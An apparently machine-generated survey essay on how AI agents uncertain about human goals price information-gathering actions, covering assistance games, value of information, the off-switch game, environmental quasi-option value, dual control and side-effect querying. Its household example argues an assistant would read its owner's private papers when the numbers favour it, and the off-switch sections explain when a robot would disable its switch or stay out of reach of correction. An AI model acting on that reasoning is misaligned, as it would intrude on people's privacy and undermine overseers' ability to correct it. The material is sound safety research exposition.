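# Information-gathering actions that themselves have consequences, in AI agents uncertain about human goals

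## Goal uncertainty, caution and the value of information

An information-gathering action is anything an agent does at least partly in order to learn, such as asking a question, running a test or looking inside a box. In AI safety research, the agent often needs to learn what people want. Designers can rarely specify everything that matters to the people a machine serves, so one line of research builds agents that treat human goals as unknown and infer them while acting. Such an agent has a reason to hold back, because it may be about to do something its user would hate, and a reason to investigate, because it could serve the user better if it knew more. These reasons conflict when the investigation itself does harm. Questions take up people's time, testing how someone reacts can frighten or change that person, and an experiment on the world can permanently remove options.

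In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians and decision theorists worked out what a piece of information is worth to someone with a choice to make. Much of the later AI research uses their result, but it holds only under certain conditions, which information-gathering actions with consequences tend to violate.

### Beliefs about what someone wants

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. In ordinary AI planning the designer hands it to the agent. Here it stands for what the human wants, and it contains a part, usually written $\theta$, that the agent cannot see. What the agent has instead is a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the values $\theta$ might take, and it revises the belief by Bayes' rule whenever the person says or does something. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*,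 write the update for a conversational assistant as

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\cdot \pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta).$$

The new belief in a goal is the old belief multiplied by the probability that a person with that goal would have done $a_t$ in situation $s_{t-1}$, rescaled so that the beliefs across all goals sum to 1. The factor $\pi$ is the human model, the agent's assumption about how people's words and actions depend on what they want.

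Suppose a household assistant finds a box of papers beside the bin and initially thinks the owner is equally likely to want them shredded or kept. It assumes that the owner leaves unwanted papers beside the bin 30% of the time and wanted papers there 20% of the time. Multiplying each rate by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.10, so its belief that the owner wants the papers shredded rises to 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. If it instead assumed that the owner leaves everything beside the bin, its belief would stay at 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that a belief update depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the one action the robot saw.

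### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Later work, including *AssistanceZero* (2025), calls it an assistance game and traces it to earlier research by Fern and colleagues on helpers that face a "hidden goal".

The game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the world, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, a starting distribution that both players know, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. In every round, both players observe the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's reward therefore depends on a parameter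 it cannot observe, and it can increase that reward by learning about $\theta$.

The human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in. An office-supplies example from the same paper shows how much they can gain. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 paperclips and 50 staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. A human with $\theta = 0.52$ very slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that began with every $\theta$ equally likely, and assumed she was working as if alone, would then estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

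Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that an assistance game reduces to a single-agent planning problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of acting without seeing the full state of the world. The robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, but the number of hidden states is still the number of world states times the number of possible goals. Earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* works with about $10^{400}$. With that many goals, an agent has to approximate, so its estimate of a question's value will also be approximate.

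### What an observation is worth

Uncertainty alone need not change what an agent does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall the well-known planning result that an agent that can never learn more about its reward function loses nothing by replacing the possible reward functions with their average. An agent that can learn more needs a way to estimate the value of what it might learn.

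The usual price is the value of information, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Write $U(a,\theta)$ for the score of action $a$ when the goal is $\theta$, and $Y$ for the observation. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid Y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)].$$

The first term is the average score when the agent observes and then picks the best action for what it saw. The second is the score of the best choice it can make now. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the same formula for perfect knowledge and for the noisy results of a study, and subtracts the cost of the study afterwards.

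For a single decision-maker, the difference is never negative. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) recounts that Savage (1954) and Good (1967) each proved this. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) presents the proof as resting on the fact that the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income does at least as well if it can choose a separate tax regime for each state as if it must choose one for the whole country, because it could always choose the national regime in every state. Likewise, an agent that has made an observation could always do what it would have done without it.

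The proof assumes that the observation is free, that it does not change the world, and that the agent can ignore it. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. Each of these assumptions can fail.

*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens (2026)* notes that a single probe can have negative net value once its cost is counted, and that the best available plan stays non-negative only because not probing is an option. Schwarz gives an example in which the knowledge itself does the harm. A reader who learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography has spoiled the novel. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver? (2020)* proves that when a second player is involved, more information can strictly hurt the person who gets it.

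One of Ahmed and Salow's counterexamples concerns a clock with no markings and 60 possible hand positions. An observer who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer can't rule out 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer now leans towards "even" and will pay 60 cents for a losing bet on it. If the hand is at an even position, the observer leans towards "odd" and makes a losing bet on that. The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly what evidence the glance gave, and philosophers dispute whether that can happen. But an assistant trying to read a person's face is less able to know exactly what evidence it has than someone reading a clock.

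### The box of papers, priced

The household assistant still believes with probability 0.6 that the owner wants the papers gone. Let shredding unwanted papers score +1, let shredding papers the owner wanted to keep cost 10, and let leaving the box alone score 0. Shredding is then worth

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4,$$

so without further information the assistant should leave the box. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it shreds in 60% of cases and leaves the box otherwise, which averages 0.6. The value of information is 0.6. Charge 0.1 for interrupting the owner, and asking is worth 0.5.

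If the owner is away, the assistant could read the papers. Assume that reading settles the matter as well as an answer would, but that the papers are private and reading them carries a 10% risk of a harm of 10. The expected harm is then 1, which reduces the value of reading from 0.6 to −0.4, worse than doing nothing. If the risk is 3%, reading is worth 0.3. Asking would still be better, but the owner cannot be reached, and reading is better than doing nothing. A helpful machine would therefore read its owner's private papers in this second case, and anyone who disagrees would have to dispute the figures used.

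Now make the mistake cheap. Let wrongly shredding the papers cost 1 instead of 10, and leave everything else alone.

| | Wrong shredding costs 10 | Wrong shredding costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shred now | −3.4 | 0.2 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the owner (cost 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Read the papers, 10% risk | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Read the papers, 3% risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of information, before costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |

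If it had to choose at once, the assistant would now shred the box, and the value of information falls to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Read from right to left, the table shows that caution and curiosity are hard to separate because higher stakes call for more caution and also make probing more valuable. If a wrong shredding has a payoff of $-L$, the value of information is the smaller of $0.4L$ and 0.6, so it grows with the stakes until $L = 1.5$ and then stays at 0.6. Beyond that point, the assistant would leave the box alone without further information, so learning more can only help it gain the +1 it would otherwise miss.

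Information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, would not reflect any of this. A truthful answer removes about 0.97 bits of uncertainty whether the loss from wrongly shredding is 10, 1 or zero. Yet if the loss is zero, the assistant can shred without asking, so the answer has no value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to information gain for this reason.

Designers have a practical reason to give agents a bonus for learning. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, starts from a classic puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100) and the other gold (+10). At even odds, opening either door is worth −45 on average. Opening a door has positive expected reward only if the chance of a tiger behind it is below 1 in 11, so the agent should listen first. Pokharel argues that POMCP, a widely used planning algorithm,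 neglects such actions when the information becomes useful only much later. Adding a term for uncertainty to the rule that picks which actions to simulate made the planner significantly better at finding its way in a hallway problem. However, a bonus for learning as such ignores whether people object to how the agent learns, so it would reward a robot for reading people's letters just as it would for looking down a hallway.

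### A probe's harm depends on the goals it is meant to reveal

The case for reading the papers depends on whether the risk is 10% or 3% (the break-even point is 6%), and the assistant has no neutral source for an estimate of the risk. The harm to the owner from a machine reading the papers depends on how much the owner cares about privacy, which is part of $\theta$. The central difficulty with information-gathering actions that have consequences is that the agent must judge the harm of a probe by the same goals that it does not know.

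If an assistant's designers never thought of privacy, and every goal it considers possible therefore treats reading as harmless, it will value reading at 0.6 and asking at 0.5. It will then read the papers even when the owner is in the next room. Experience may not correct this, because the assistant learns from reading whether to shred the papers, but learns that the owner minded only if the owner finds out and complains.

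A designer could forbid every probe that might do harm, but this goes too far, because asking the owner also has drawbacks. The assistant could ask permission before probing. In the box example this is pointless, since an owner who can answer that question can also answer the one about shredding. Asking permission makes more sense when a person can say what she would mind more easily than what she wants, but the agent must still use its same incomplete belief to decide which actions need permission.

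### Deferring to a human as a way of asking

"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone, given that a machine with a fixed objective usually does better by disabling the switch. The robot is considering an action $a$ but does not know its value to the human, $U_a$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

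The box of papers fits this game without any change of numbers. The action is shredding, and $U_a$ is +1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A rational owner stops the assistant exactly when $U_a$ is negative, so waiting is worth 0.6. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,0.6 \times 1,\; 0.4 \times 10\,\} = 0.6,$$

and with a loss of 1 it is 0.4. These are the values of information from the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say as much, describing their result as "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's hand on it tells the robot something. If the robot already knew $U_a$ for certain, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance that the human might err would be a reason not to.

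Good's theorem assumes that an agent can ignore what it learns, but a robot that waits cannot ignore the answer, because the human's decision takes effect. Waiting is therefore worse than not consulting the human if the human's decisions are bad enough. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, the assistant shreds half the time and waiting is worth −1.7. If the owner errs at a fixed rate $e$ in both directions, waiting is worth $0.6 - 4.6e$, and the assistant does better to leave the box once the owner is wrong more than about 13% of the time. With the smaller loss, it would tolerate an error rate of up to 40% before preferring to shred straight away. The paper's own model of human error is more favorable to waiting, because people in that model err mostly when little is at stake. Its example of the bad case is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler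 an off switch.

A designer can make a robot more deferential, up to a point, by making it less sure of everything, but the robot then becomes less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The more serious limitation, which the authors state, is that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the box example, the papers are that other source. If the risk from reading them falls below 1%, reading is worth more than asking, and an assistant that deferred only to get information no longer has a reason to defer.

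Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises a more basic objection to the argument, which is that an AI agent might not value learning, and one that does might not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences. Later versions of the game preserve part of the original result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examine whether the incentive survives when several agents act together. The analysis changes again when the robot can see things that the human cannot.

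### Why uncertainty keeps options open

An agent that expects to learn the true goal later has a reason to leave things as they are even if it can do nothing to learn sooner. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human reveals the whole reward function at some random moment and until then says nothing. When the chance of hearing it is the same $p$ at every step, the best policy before that moment is the one that maximises

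$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with later steps discounted a little more heavily than usual. The first term is the average reward of being in state $s$, taken over all the goals the human might have. The second is how well the agent could do from $s$ onwards once it knew the real one. A state from which many goals are still within reach scores well on the second term. This is option-preserving behaviour, and it needs no separate rule against irreversible actions. Shredding scores badly because no later plan brings the papers back.

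In the box example, the effect is clearest when a mistake does little harm. If a mistake loses 1 and the assistant never expects to hear from the owner, it shreds the box at once, for an expected value of 0.2. Suppose instead that there is a probability $q$ that the owner will say tomorrow what to do, and that otherwise the box stays where it is. Leaving the box is then worth $0.6q$, which is more than 0.2 when $q$ is above one third. Economists call this gain the value of waiting. It disappears if the owner's answer is too far off. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected delay grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward, which here means shredding the box.

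They warn that the second term may also lead an agent that wants to stay able to pursue many goals to stay out of reach of people who would correct it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent cannot influence when the human speaks up. The same assumption excludes probing, since no action would make the human speak up sooner, so the agent never has to choose between keeping the papers safe and opening the box.

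## Irreversible development and cautious control before AI

The agent that Turner and colleagues describe learns the true goal at a time it cannot influence. Environmental economists made much the same assumption in the 1970s, when they analyzed whether to build on land that nobody could later restore, and in the 1980s they debated what happens when that assumption is dropped. Control engineers never made it, because they steer machines whose response they only partly know, and they also measure a machine each time they act on it.

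### Land that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, later or never. The planner knows the immediate benefits of development, but not how its later benefits will compare with those of the wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both concluded that even a risk-neutral planner will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages.

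An invented example shows why. Suppose that in the second of two periods a developed tract will be worth either +2 or −3, with equal probability, and an undeveloped one will be worth 0. Development is worth −0.5 on average, so a planner who has waited and learned nothing will leave the land undeveloped and get 0. If the planner learns which value is correct between the two periods, perhaps from a botanical survey that was going ahead anyway, they will develop only in the good case, and waiting will be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 on average.

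Let developing at once also bring in a known amount $B$ in the first period. The total from developing now is then $B - 0.5$. A planner who expects no news compares this with 0 and develops if $B$ is above 0.5. A planner who expects the news compares it with 1.0 and develops only if $B$ is above 1.5. The difference of 1.0 is the quasi-option value,

$$\mathrm{QOV} = \hat V(0) - V^*(0),$$

where $\hat V(0)$ is the expected total from leaving the land alone in the first period when an answer is on its way, and $V^*(0)$ is the same total when none is coming. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, interpret it as a tax on development. A planner who ignored the coming news but had to pay this tax would make the right choice.

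Immediate development can still be the right choice despite the tax. The economist Freeman claimed that quasi-option value could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. In the example, the net benefit of waiting for the news is $1.5 - B$. When $B$ is 2, this is negative, so the planner should build at once even though the quasi-option value is 1.0.

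Quasi-option value is the value of information on the condition that the planner leaves the land alone in the first period. Without that condition, the value of information depends on what the planner would have done anyway:

| Immediate gain from developing, $B$ | Develop now | Wait, no news | Wait, news arrives | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
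| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the planner builds in the first period regardless, so news in the second period is useless. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove in *Option Value* that the conditional value is never smaller than the unconditional value.

If development is worthwhile on average, waiting also preserves the option to develop later without having learned anything. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, counts the value of this option separately from quasi-option value. In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so starting now is worth 1. With a discount factor of $\beta$, starting next period regardless of the news is worth $\beta$, and starting next period only if the news is good is worth $1.5\beta$. Of that $1.5\beta$, $0.5\beta$ is quasi-option value and the remaining $\beta$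 comes from being able to start late. The planner should wait if $1.5\beta$ exceeds 1, which happens when $\beta$ is above two thirds.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper also tries to estimate a realistic option value. In the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn that breeders might cross with the cultivated plant. The paper assumes that preserving the habitat has a 25% chance of yielding any benefit and that developing it has a 90% chance. Although the expected future benefit is much larger for developing ($3.111 billion) than for preserving ($0.763 billion), a planner who waits can still develop in the second period, and the option value comes to $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore wait unless developing now brings in at least that much more in the first period than preserving does. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical.

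Economists have since found limits to the argument. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows that the prospect of better information increases conservation only if some possible findings would be good news for the developer and others bad. If every finding would lead to the same choice, the prospect changes nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, reports that some conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop part of a tract instead of all or none. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than most economists recognized, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

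### When only development gives the answer

In all of these models, new information arrives regardless of what the planner does. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984) considered what happens if the planner can learn about development only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and the original case independent learning. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a geological structure holds commercial quantities.

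Dependent learning reverses the advice, although only the source of the information has changed. The stakes, the probabilities and the permanence of the damage are the same as before. In the invented example with $B = 0$, a planner who waits learns nothing by the second period, so waiting is worth 0. A pilot project that reveals the answer raises this value to 1.0 before costs, so it is worth doing at any cost below 1.0.

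The pilot may itself be irreversible. If it permanently develops a fraction $f$ of the tract, the planner goes on to develop the rest in the good case and is stuck with the pilot in the bad one. The expected value is

$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 3f = 1 - 1.5f,$$

so a pilot on a tenth of the land is worth 0.85, and one that needs more than two thirds of it is worse than doing nothing. Here the pilot reveals everything however small it is, as Freeman assumed, and the planner should obviously make it as small as possible. But if nobody can learn anything until builders have covered 70% of the tract, the planner should not start. Fisher and Hanemann say that the policy implications depend crucially on this relation between the amount of development and the amount learned.

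In intermediate cases, the answer arrives by itself with some probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $q$, and a pilot that guarantees the answer adds only $1 - q$. At $q = 0.8$, the planner should give up no more than 0.2 for the pilot. Estimating a probe's value therefore requires estimating what the planner would have learned without it.

Fisher and Hanemann accept the logic of dependent learning but doubt that it covers most disputes over wild land. They argue that the main uncertainty in these disputes is usually about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which scientists resolve through research, such as testing native plants for medicinal properties. Somebody has to decide to do that research and pay for it, but it does not require developing the land. Graham-Tomasi agrees that dependent learning undermines the standard results, and adds that in many circumstances people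 will learn more by conserving. Whether development or conservation teaches more depends on the case, and the answer can differ for two unknowns in the same place. For example, building an exploratory road may help geologists locate oil but destroy the habitat that biologists wanted to survey.

### Caution and probing in control theory

In a series of papers in 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum called the engineers' version of this problem dual control, because the controller has to steer a system and learn about it with the same actions. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) say that an action has Feldbaum's "dual effect" if, besides changing the system's state, it can change how well the controller can later estimate that state, which may include unknown parameters.

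They also use a distinction from their 1974 paper between feedback and closed-loop controllers. A feedback controller updates its estimates after each measurement but does not plan for future ones. A closed-loop controller also estimates how informative future measurements will be, which gives it a reason to act in order to learn. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, had concluded that outside a standard class of problems, a control law may need separate terms for caution and probing.

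A single dial is enough to derive the caution term. Turning the dial by $u$ changes the output by $bu$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The controller wants a change of $r$. It does not know the gain $b$, for which its belief has mean $m$ and variance $P$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - bu - \text{noise})^2\big] = (r - mu)^2 + Pu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The first term is the error if the gain were exactly $m$. The second is a penalty for acting through a gain the controller is unsure of, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $-2m(r - mu) + 2Pu = 0$, and therefore

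$$u = \frac{r\,m}{m^2 + P}.$$

*Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, includes a more general version of this rule, which engineers call the cautious controller. A controller that ignores the uncertainty sets $P$ to zero and chooses $u = r/m$.

With $m = 0.2$ and $P = 1$, the cautious controller turns the dial by $0.19r$ and the other controller turns it by $5r$. If the belief about the gain is a normal distribution, there is a 42% chance that the dial works in the opposite direction from the one the controller expects. For a single step, caution is clearly right, because with $r = 1$ and no noise the expected squared error is 25 for the large turn, 1 for not touching the dial and 0.96 for the cautious turn.

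It is also why the controller learns so little. Each measurement adds $u^2/\sigma^2$ to $1/P$, the precision of the belief about the gain. The cautious input is 1/26 the size of the other input, so it yields 1/676 as much information in that step.

### The turn-off effect

Engineers call the result the turn-off effect. Uncertainty about the gain leads the controller to act weakly, and weak actions reveal little about the gain, so the uncertainty persists. If $\sigma^2$ is also 1 and the estimate of the gain happens to stay at 0.2, the cautious controller reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.65 in ten steps. It needs 35 steps to become as sure of the gain as the reckless controller is after one.

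The cautious controller eventually succeeds if the gain is fixed, but it may not if the gain drifts. Under the cautious rule, one measurement reduces the variance by at most $m^2r^2/\sigma^2$, which is 0.04 here. If drift adds more than 0.04 per step, the variance keeps rising and the inputs keep shrinking as long as the estimate stays at 0.2. DTU Compute accordingly recommends the cautious controller for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

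A probe would break the loop, but it would increase the error at first. If the controller turns the dial by 1 instead of 0.19, the expected squared error on that step rises from 0.96 to 1.64. But the variance falls to 0.5 at once, while the cautious controller needs 15 steps to reach that level. If the controller's belief is normally distributed, the better estimate reduces the expected error on the next step from about 0.93 to 0.64. Such reductions make up for the extra 0.68 within about three steps. If the controller had only one step left after this one, probing would increase its total expected error.

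When the estimated gain is exactly zero, the cautious rule gives an input of zero and the controller never learns anything. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared five algorithms on a two-step problem of this kind, using 10,000 simulated runs. Four set the initial input to zero, and their average cost was 24.10. The fifth, which had an explicit term for the benefit of probing, set it to 2.40 and reduced the average cost to 18.70. A search found that the best input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60, so the probing algorithm did much better than the others but probed too hard.

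This was the only one of their seven cases in which probing mattered more than caution. In the other six, the probing algorithm did worse than a simpler one that allowed for uncertainty but did not plan to reduce it. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to "accidental learning", in which a controller with a nonzero estimate turns the dial anyway and learns something about the gain. Changing only the initial estimate, from 0 to −0.5, brought the simpler algorithm's cost to 12.53, against an optimum of 12.50, so deliberate probing could hardly improve on it. The planner's pilot likewise lost its value when the answer was likely to arrive without it.

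Longer problems leave more time to use what a probe reveals, but they are also much harder to solve. *Probabilistic control*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the exact dual controller intractable and says that approximations generally lose some part of caution, exploration or the future value of information. According to the control theorist Björn Wittenmark, many of these approximations start from a cautious controller and add a term to its loss for the quality of its estimates. This term can encourage probing only if it depends on the input the controller is about to choose.

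### From unknown facts to unknown goals

The turn-off effect also applies to an assistant that is unsure what its owner wants. The assistant in the earlier example leaves the box of papers alone because wrongly shredding them would mean a loss of 10. If its owner comments only on things it does, it learns nothing by leaving the box, so its belief stays at 0.6 and it will leave the next box as well. It is in the same position as Miller and Lad's planner, and asking the owner would serve the same purpose as the pilot project.

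The cautious formula does not carry over so easily. Suppose the controller knows how the dial works but not what people want from it, so that the target $r$ has mean $\bar r$ and variance $V$. The expected squared error becomes

$$(\bar r - bu)^2 + V + \sigma^2.$$

$V$ does not depend on $u$, so the controller acts exactly as if $\bar r$ were known to be the true target, with no added caution. It also has no reason to probe with the dial, because readings of the output contain no information about the target. The caution in the control problem comes from not knowing what an action will do. Uncertainty about goals produces caution only when combined with something else, such as losses that are larger on one side than on the other (−10 against +1 for the papers), or an irreversible action together with a prospect of learning more.

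Both older literatures also assume that the objective is known when they weigh the harm of a probe against its benefit. The controller measures the damage from a large input in squared error, the same unit as the benefit. The planner knows what would be given up to run the pilot. The assistant deciding whether to read its owner's private papers could not calculate the harm, because it depended on its owner's goals, which the assistant did not know.

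Economists treat some human values as unknown. Graham-Tomasi mentions surveys of what people would pay for a wilderness, and studies that infer its value from what visitors spend to get there. Both are attempts to learn what people want, but in his model the information arrives regardless of what the planner chooses, so a survey cannot alter the forest or the preferences it measures.

An engineer's controller can also measure its own error after each turn of the dial by comparing the output with the target. An assistant that has shredded the papers cannot tell from the result whether it made a mistake, because the space beside the bin is empty whether or not the owner wanted to keep them.

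## A household robot that asks which side effects are allowed

A robot that cannot recognize its own mistakes can still avoid many of them by changing nothing without permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies this rule to a household robot and works out which permissions it should ask for. Users rarely have the time or foresight to list everything they care about, and answering questions about every object in the house would be very tedious, so the robot needs to find the few questions whose answers could improve its plan.

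### Unknown means locked

The robot describes the world as a list of features, such as its own position, the state of each door and the cleanliness of each carpet. It knows how its actions change each one, but not which changes the user minds. Free features are ones it knows it may change, such as its position. Locked features are ones it knows it must not change, such as the condition of a vase the user has warned it about. All other features are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

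Within these limits, the robot looks for the best policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. The robot chooses $x$ to solve

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

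$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.}$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\delta$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The first constraint lets the robot act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The second rules out every state in which something forbidden has been changed, even temporarily, so the robot may not open an unknown door even if it then closes it.

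Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids the problem that the assistant had with its owner's private papers, because it never estimates how much harm a change would do. It rules out every change that might be unwelcome, however small, and can learn only by asking.

### Which features are worth asking about

In the paper's main example, the robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor plan and has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. Door d1 is open, while d2 and d3 are closed. There is a carpet on the shortest route and there are three boxes, which may contain fragile things. Depending on what the user permits, one of four routes is best:

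| Route | What it changes | When the robot would take it |
|---|---|---|
| π1: across the carpet | carpet | The carpet may get dirty |
| π2: through d1, moving b1, then through d2 | b1, d2 | Carpet locked, b1 and d2 free |
| π3: through d1, moving b2, then through d2 | b2, d2 | Carpet and b1 locked, b2 and d2 free |
| π4: through d1, around all the boxes, then through d2 | d2 | Carpet, b1 and b2 locked, d2 free |

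Zhang and colleagues call these the dominating policies. If $\Phi_?$ is the set of unknown features and $\Pi_\Phi$ is the set of policies that leave the features in $\Phi$ (and all those known to be locked) unchanged, the dominating policies are

$$\Gamma = \Big\{ \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\Phi} V^\pi : \Phi \subseteq \Phi_? \Big\},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

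Box b3 and door d3 do not appear in the table. The robot's plan would be the same whether or not it had permission to move b3, so the value of information is zero and the robot should never ask. Boxes b1 and b2 are relevant, but each appears only together with d2. If d2 has to stay shut, permission to move a box opens no new route, so asking about the boxes makes sense only if d2 may be opened. Even then, the answer is useless if the robot may cross the carpet.

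With one carpet, three boxes and three doors, there are 128 possible sets of locked features, and a brute-force search would solve a linear program for each. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm solves only five. It first locks nothing and finds π1, which shows that the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and finds π2, which adds b1 and d2 to the list of relevant features. Locking the carpet and b1 gives π3, locking the carpet and d2 leaves no route, and locking the carpet and both relevant boxes gives π4. The other 11 combinations of the four relevant features would only repeat earlier results. In the worst case, the number of programs still doubles with each relevant feature.

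### Choosing a question of limited size

Suppose the robot already knows a slow route that changes nothing, and that it may interrupt the user once to ask about at most $k$ features. If it asks about the set $\Phi_q$ and the user would in fact allow changes to $\Phi_c$, the robot gains permission only for the features in both sets. It can then achieve

$$u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\Phi_? \setminus (\Phi_q \cap \Phi_c)}} V^\pi.$$

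To judge a query, the robot looks for the case in which some other query of the same size would have done better by the widest margin. This margin is the query's maximum regret:

$$MR(\Phi_q) = \max_{|\Phi_{q'}| = k}\; \max_{\Phi_c \subseteq \Phi_?} \big[u(\Phi_{q'},\Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)\big].$$

The minimax-regret query is the one for which this number is smallest.

In an invented example, π1, π2, π3 and π4 save 10, 6, 5 and 4 steps compared with the slow route, and $k$ is 2.

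| Query | Worst case | Steps saved after the best other query | Steps saved after this query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and d2 | Only b1 and d2 are free | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Carpet and b1 | Only b1 and d2 are free | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b1 and d2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b1 and b2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and d2. If it could ask about a third feature, it would add b1, which would reduce the maximum regret to 1.

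The method needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can supply them, but it can waste questions when they are available. If the robot could ask about only one feature, it would choose the carpet, even if the user was almost certain to refuse. With a 1% chance of permission for the carpet and a 50% chance for d2, asking about the carpet saves 0.1 steps on average, while asking about d2 saves 2.

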